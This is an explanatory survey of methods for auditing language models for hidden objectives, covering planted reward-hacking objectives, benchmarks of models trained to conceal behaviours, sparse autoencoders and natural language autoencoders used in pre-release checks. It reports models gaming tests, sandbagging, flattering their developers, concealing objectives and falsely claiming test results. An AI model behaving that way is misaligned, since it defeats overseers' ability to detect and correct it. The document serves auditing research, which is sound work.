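Training produces directions without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or another model names each one by reading the texts on which it is most active and identifying what they have in common. The name is a hypothesis, and testing it requires an intervention such as the steering Wang and colleagues used.

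### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An auditor who has both the original and the fine-tuned model can look for what changed. The simplest method gives both models the same ordinary texts and averages the difference between their representations:

**δ** = average of (**h**_after − **h**_before)

Suppose the texts are a recipe, a weather report and a football result. The original model represents them as (2, 0), (1, 0.1) and (3, −0.1), and the fine-tuned model as (2.1, 1), (0.9, 1.1) and (3, 0.9). The average difference is (0, 1). If the second number is otherwise high only in texts about animal welfare, the fine-tuning data was probably about animal welfare, even though none of the three texts is.

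According to Sheshadri and colleagues, Julian Minder and others gave a language-model agent such comparisons in 2025, and the agent inferred the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

But the subtraction removes inherited features, which are what the auditor is looking for. If the original model's second number had already been 1 on all three texts, the difference would be about zero. Comparing two base models would avoid this, but their representations have no common coordinates, so the second number in Llama need not correspond to anything in Gemma. Christian and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing the models' word probabilities instead of their internals.

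### A search for a planted objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find an objective deliberately trained into a language model. They gave the model the objective of reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of them found it.

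The result is good evidence that a concealed objective can leave enough traces for people to find it, but some of those traces were in the training data. In a later online discussion, Marks said SAEs had at first seemed the best technique for the task, but semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, turned out to be a good alternative. Marks took this mainly as a sign that auditors need interpretability less than expected, because they can learn so much by searching the training data.

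The investigation also popularised questioning a model outside its usual role, either by having it write the user's next message or by having it continue raw text with no assistant or user. Both methods became standard tools in later benchmarks.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A contest between human teams is hard to repeat because the teams can't search again for an objective they already know. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the investigator and built 56 models for it to audit. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as deferring to users who are wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents about the model. They then trained each version not to confess, either by only having it imitate discreet answers or by also penalising confessions.

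The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most trials it had one additional tool. After each investigation it submitted ten guesses, and the trial counted as a success if any was right. The experimenters ran 16 trials for each model and tool.

| Additional tool | Reads or changes internals? | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5 |
| Continuing raw text, many generated prompts | No | 58.0 |
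| Writing the user's message, many generated prompts | No | 53.2 |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, many generated prompts | No | 51.6 |
| The same three methods, without generated prompts | No | 34.5–35.0 |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | No | 30.9 |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3 |

The three most successful tools all used a second language model to write varied prompts. When a tool didn't do this, the investigator often failed to use it. In two thirds of the trials where the investigator could prompt the model to continue raw text, it never did.

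Tools that use a model's internals helped most when the model had learned from documents and had only been trained to imitate discreet answers. Five such tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but having the model continue raw text from generated prompts raised it to 86.6%. When training had penalised confessions, the internal tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than chat alone. The hardest models to audit had learned from conversations and then been penalised for confessing, and no tool raised success on them by more than 2.1 points.

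Relevant evidence did not always help the investigator. In one version of a model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the investigator found the scepticism in 1 of 16 trials using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE added, because SAE features about AI governance prompted questions about policy. Another model cheated on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. The SAE revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Steering models towards honesty made the results worse because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have.

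Questioning was also the only method that exposed a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and treated everyone else normally. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator followed this lead and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 trials, depending on how the experimenters had planted it.

On this benchmark, the best ways of questioning a model worked better than the tools that use its internals. That may not hold for every fault, since Sheshadri and colleagues cite another contest in which questioning was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. They also expect a more capable investigator to make better use of raw evidence.

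A second benchmark, *How to train your model organism* (2026), planted biases about race, gender and age in models that answer clinical questions. Starting from ten of a model's biased answers, the investigator identified racial bias most often and age bias least often. When it could only question a model, its success had a rank correlation of 0.79 with how often that model put its bias into words. Questioning therefore works best on models that come close to stating the fault themselves, which a model with an unplanned objective may never do.

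### Negative results for sparse autoencoders

SAEs had done poorly in practical tests before these benchmarks. In 2025, Lewis Smith, Sen Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to detect harmful requests inside Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model. They compared a linear probe on the whole representation with probes limited to a few SAE features. They expected the limited probes to be more reliable under new conditions, because a probe with less to choose from should pick up fewer misleading correlations.

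The team trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, which used different tricks to disguise harmful requests or make harmless ones look harmful. The ordinary probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new requests, higher than the best single SAE feature. Probes with five or more features were nearly perfect on requests like those in training but lost more accuracy on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

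The SAE did find a Clever Hans feature in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless requests included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. The team removed differences of this kind before the comparison, which also kept the ordinary probe from learning them, so the comparison understates how useful SAEs can be for checking a dataset. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found misleading correlations about as well with simpler methods, such as looking up the texts in the pretraining data that an ordinary probe scores highest.

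Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform the field and gave them lower priority, but still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic doubt. In tests on artificial data whose features were all known, SAEs recovered only 9% of the features. Finding no worrying feature in a dictionary this incomplete is weak evidence that the model has none.

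Marks objected that the harmful-request test didn't measure what SAEs are for. Even a perfect dictionary of the model's concepts might not make a probe generalize better, and an ordinary probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, which someone looking for an unknown objective doesn't have. This is a sound reason not to judge SAEs' usefulness for auditing by that test, but it doesn't explain why they also helped the investigator in AuditBench so little.

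Marks expects most of the benefit of interpretability to come from another problem, in which people already suspect a cue but can't collect examples that separate it from the intended feature. For example, a model meant to give the right answer might instead give the answer a person believes is right. The same ambiguity was present for the code classifier that learned to predict its engineer's verdict. Marks and others had used SAE features to remove gender information from an occupation classifier without using gender labels, but deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it looked and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones.

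### Translating internals into English

Since then, researchers have developed tools that describe a representation in sentences rather than with a fixed dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first describes a representation **h** in text, and the second tries to rebuild **h** from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. In their models, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance.

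The method has helped to explain at least one unplanned fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case where it switched to Russian, the descriptions repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was really Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not. However, the researchers were explaining behaviour they had already seen, which is easier than predicting it.

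Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on the model that Marks's teams had investigated. Agents given the descriptions found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than other agents, and could succeed without the training data. Their success rates were still low. According to a summary by Noqta, a technology site, they were 12% to 15%, compared with under 3% for the other agents.

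The descriptions can contain false statements. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. Training rewards only reconstruction, so it doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore rely more on themes that recur over several neighbouring words than on single details.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how useful the descriptions are, using the small model Qwen3-8B. Qwen identified the native language of an essay's author better from descriptions of its own internals than from the essay itself. The descriptions can therefore bring out information that a model encodes but does not report. Every test score rose over the first 100 steps of training, but some fell over the next 400 while the reconstructions kept improving.

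Another test examined whether Qwen's use of a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If it chose a wrong answer, the experimenters removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed, and a judge tried to predict the result from the description. Neither longer training nor better input improved performance on this test. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related finding by Adam Karvonen and others, in which several tools that read a model's internals were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for auditing, because attributing an objective to a model means predicting what it would do in other circumstances.

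### What Anthropic inspects before release

Anthropic now uses these tools before releasing its models. The summary *White-Box Interpretability* says that for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot taken during or after post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's card for Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user while its internals indicated that it represented those actions as transgressive.

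Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. An investigator built on Claude read transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, along with a natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's internals. It looked for places where the internals differed from what the model wrote. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

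In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game and stated that one version "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it could not run code. The descriptions at those words referred to an invented experiment, which anyone could confirm from the transcript. Another transcript was a long simulated conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model. The model behaved well, but the descriptions repeatedly referred to grading, which nobody had mentioned. Other findings included representations of user approval that the model had never received. Anthropic judged that none of these patterns indicated significant misalignment.

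The review covered only transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so it couldn't estimate how common the patterns were or find a fault that left no visible sign. All the work on internals used an early snapshot, not the released version. That snapshot already answered users as an assistant, and the section doesn't report inspecting the purely pretrained model. The card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on internals, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics of a review.

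A company that controls every later stage of training can reasonably focus on auditing the assistant, because users never interact with the base model. This reasoning doesn't apply to an open base model, because thousands of other developers decide how to train it further.

### From planted objectives to inherited ones

Success at finding planted objectives may overstate how well the same tools would find an unplanned feature in a base model. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's representations, whereas a fault that arose on its own may be more spread out. Their investigator also knew there was something to find. Every target had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

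Such false alarms are likely with base models, because any model trained on enough fiction represents villains. Base models are easy to prompt because they have no assistant role to get around, but the prompt determines which character the model writes. A menacing continuation may only show that the model can write menacing characters.

An auditor could correctly identify a problem in a pretrained model and still wrongly predict how the model will behave after further training. An auditor would have had good reason to flag the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on stories of bad AI, but after further training these models were less misaligned than the ordinary model.

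Models like those could be used in a more relevant benchmark. Researchers could pretrain several base models on texts that differ in known ways, include ordinary models as controls, and let auditors inspect only the base models. The auditors would predict which models would misbehave after further training. The researchers would then fine-tune every model on several different datasets and run crossed tests. They would score both correct warnings and false alarms, and compare auditors using tools that read the models' internals with auditors who could only prompt the base models.
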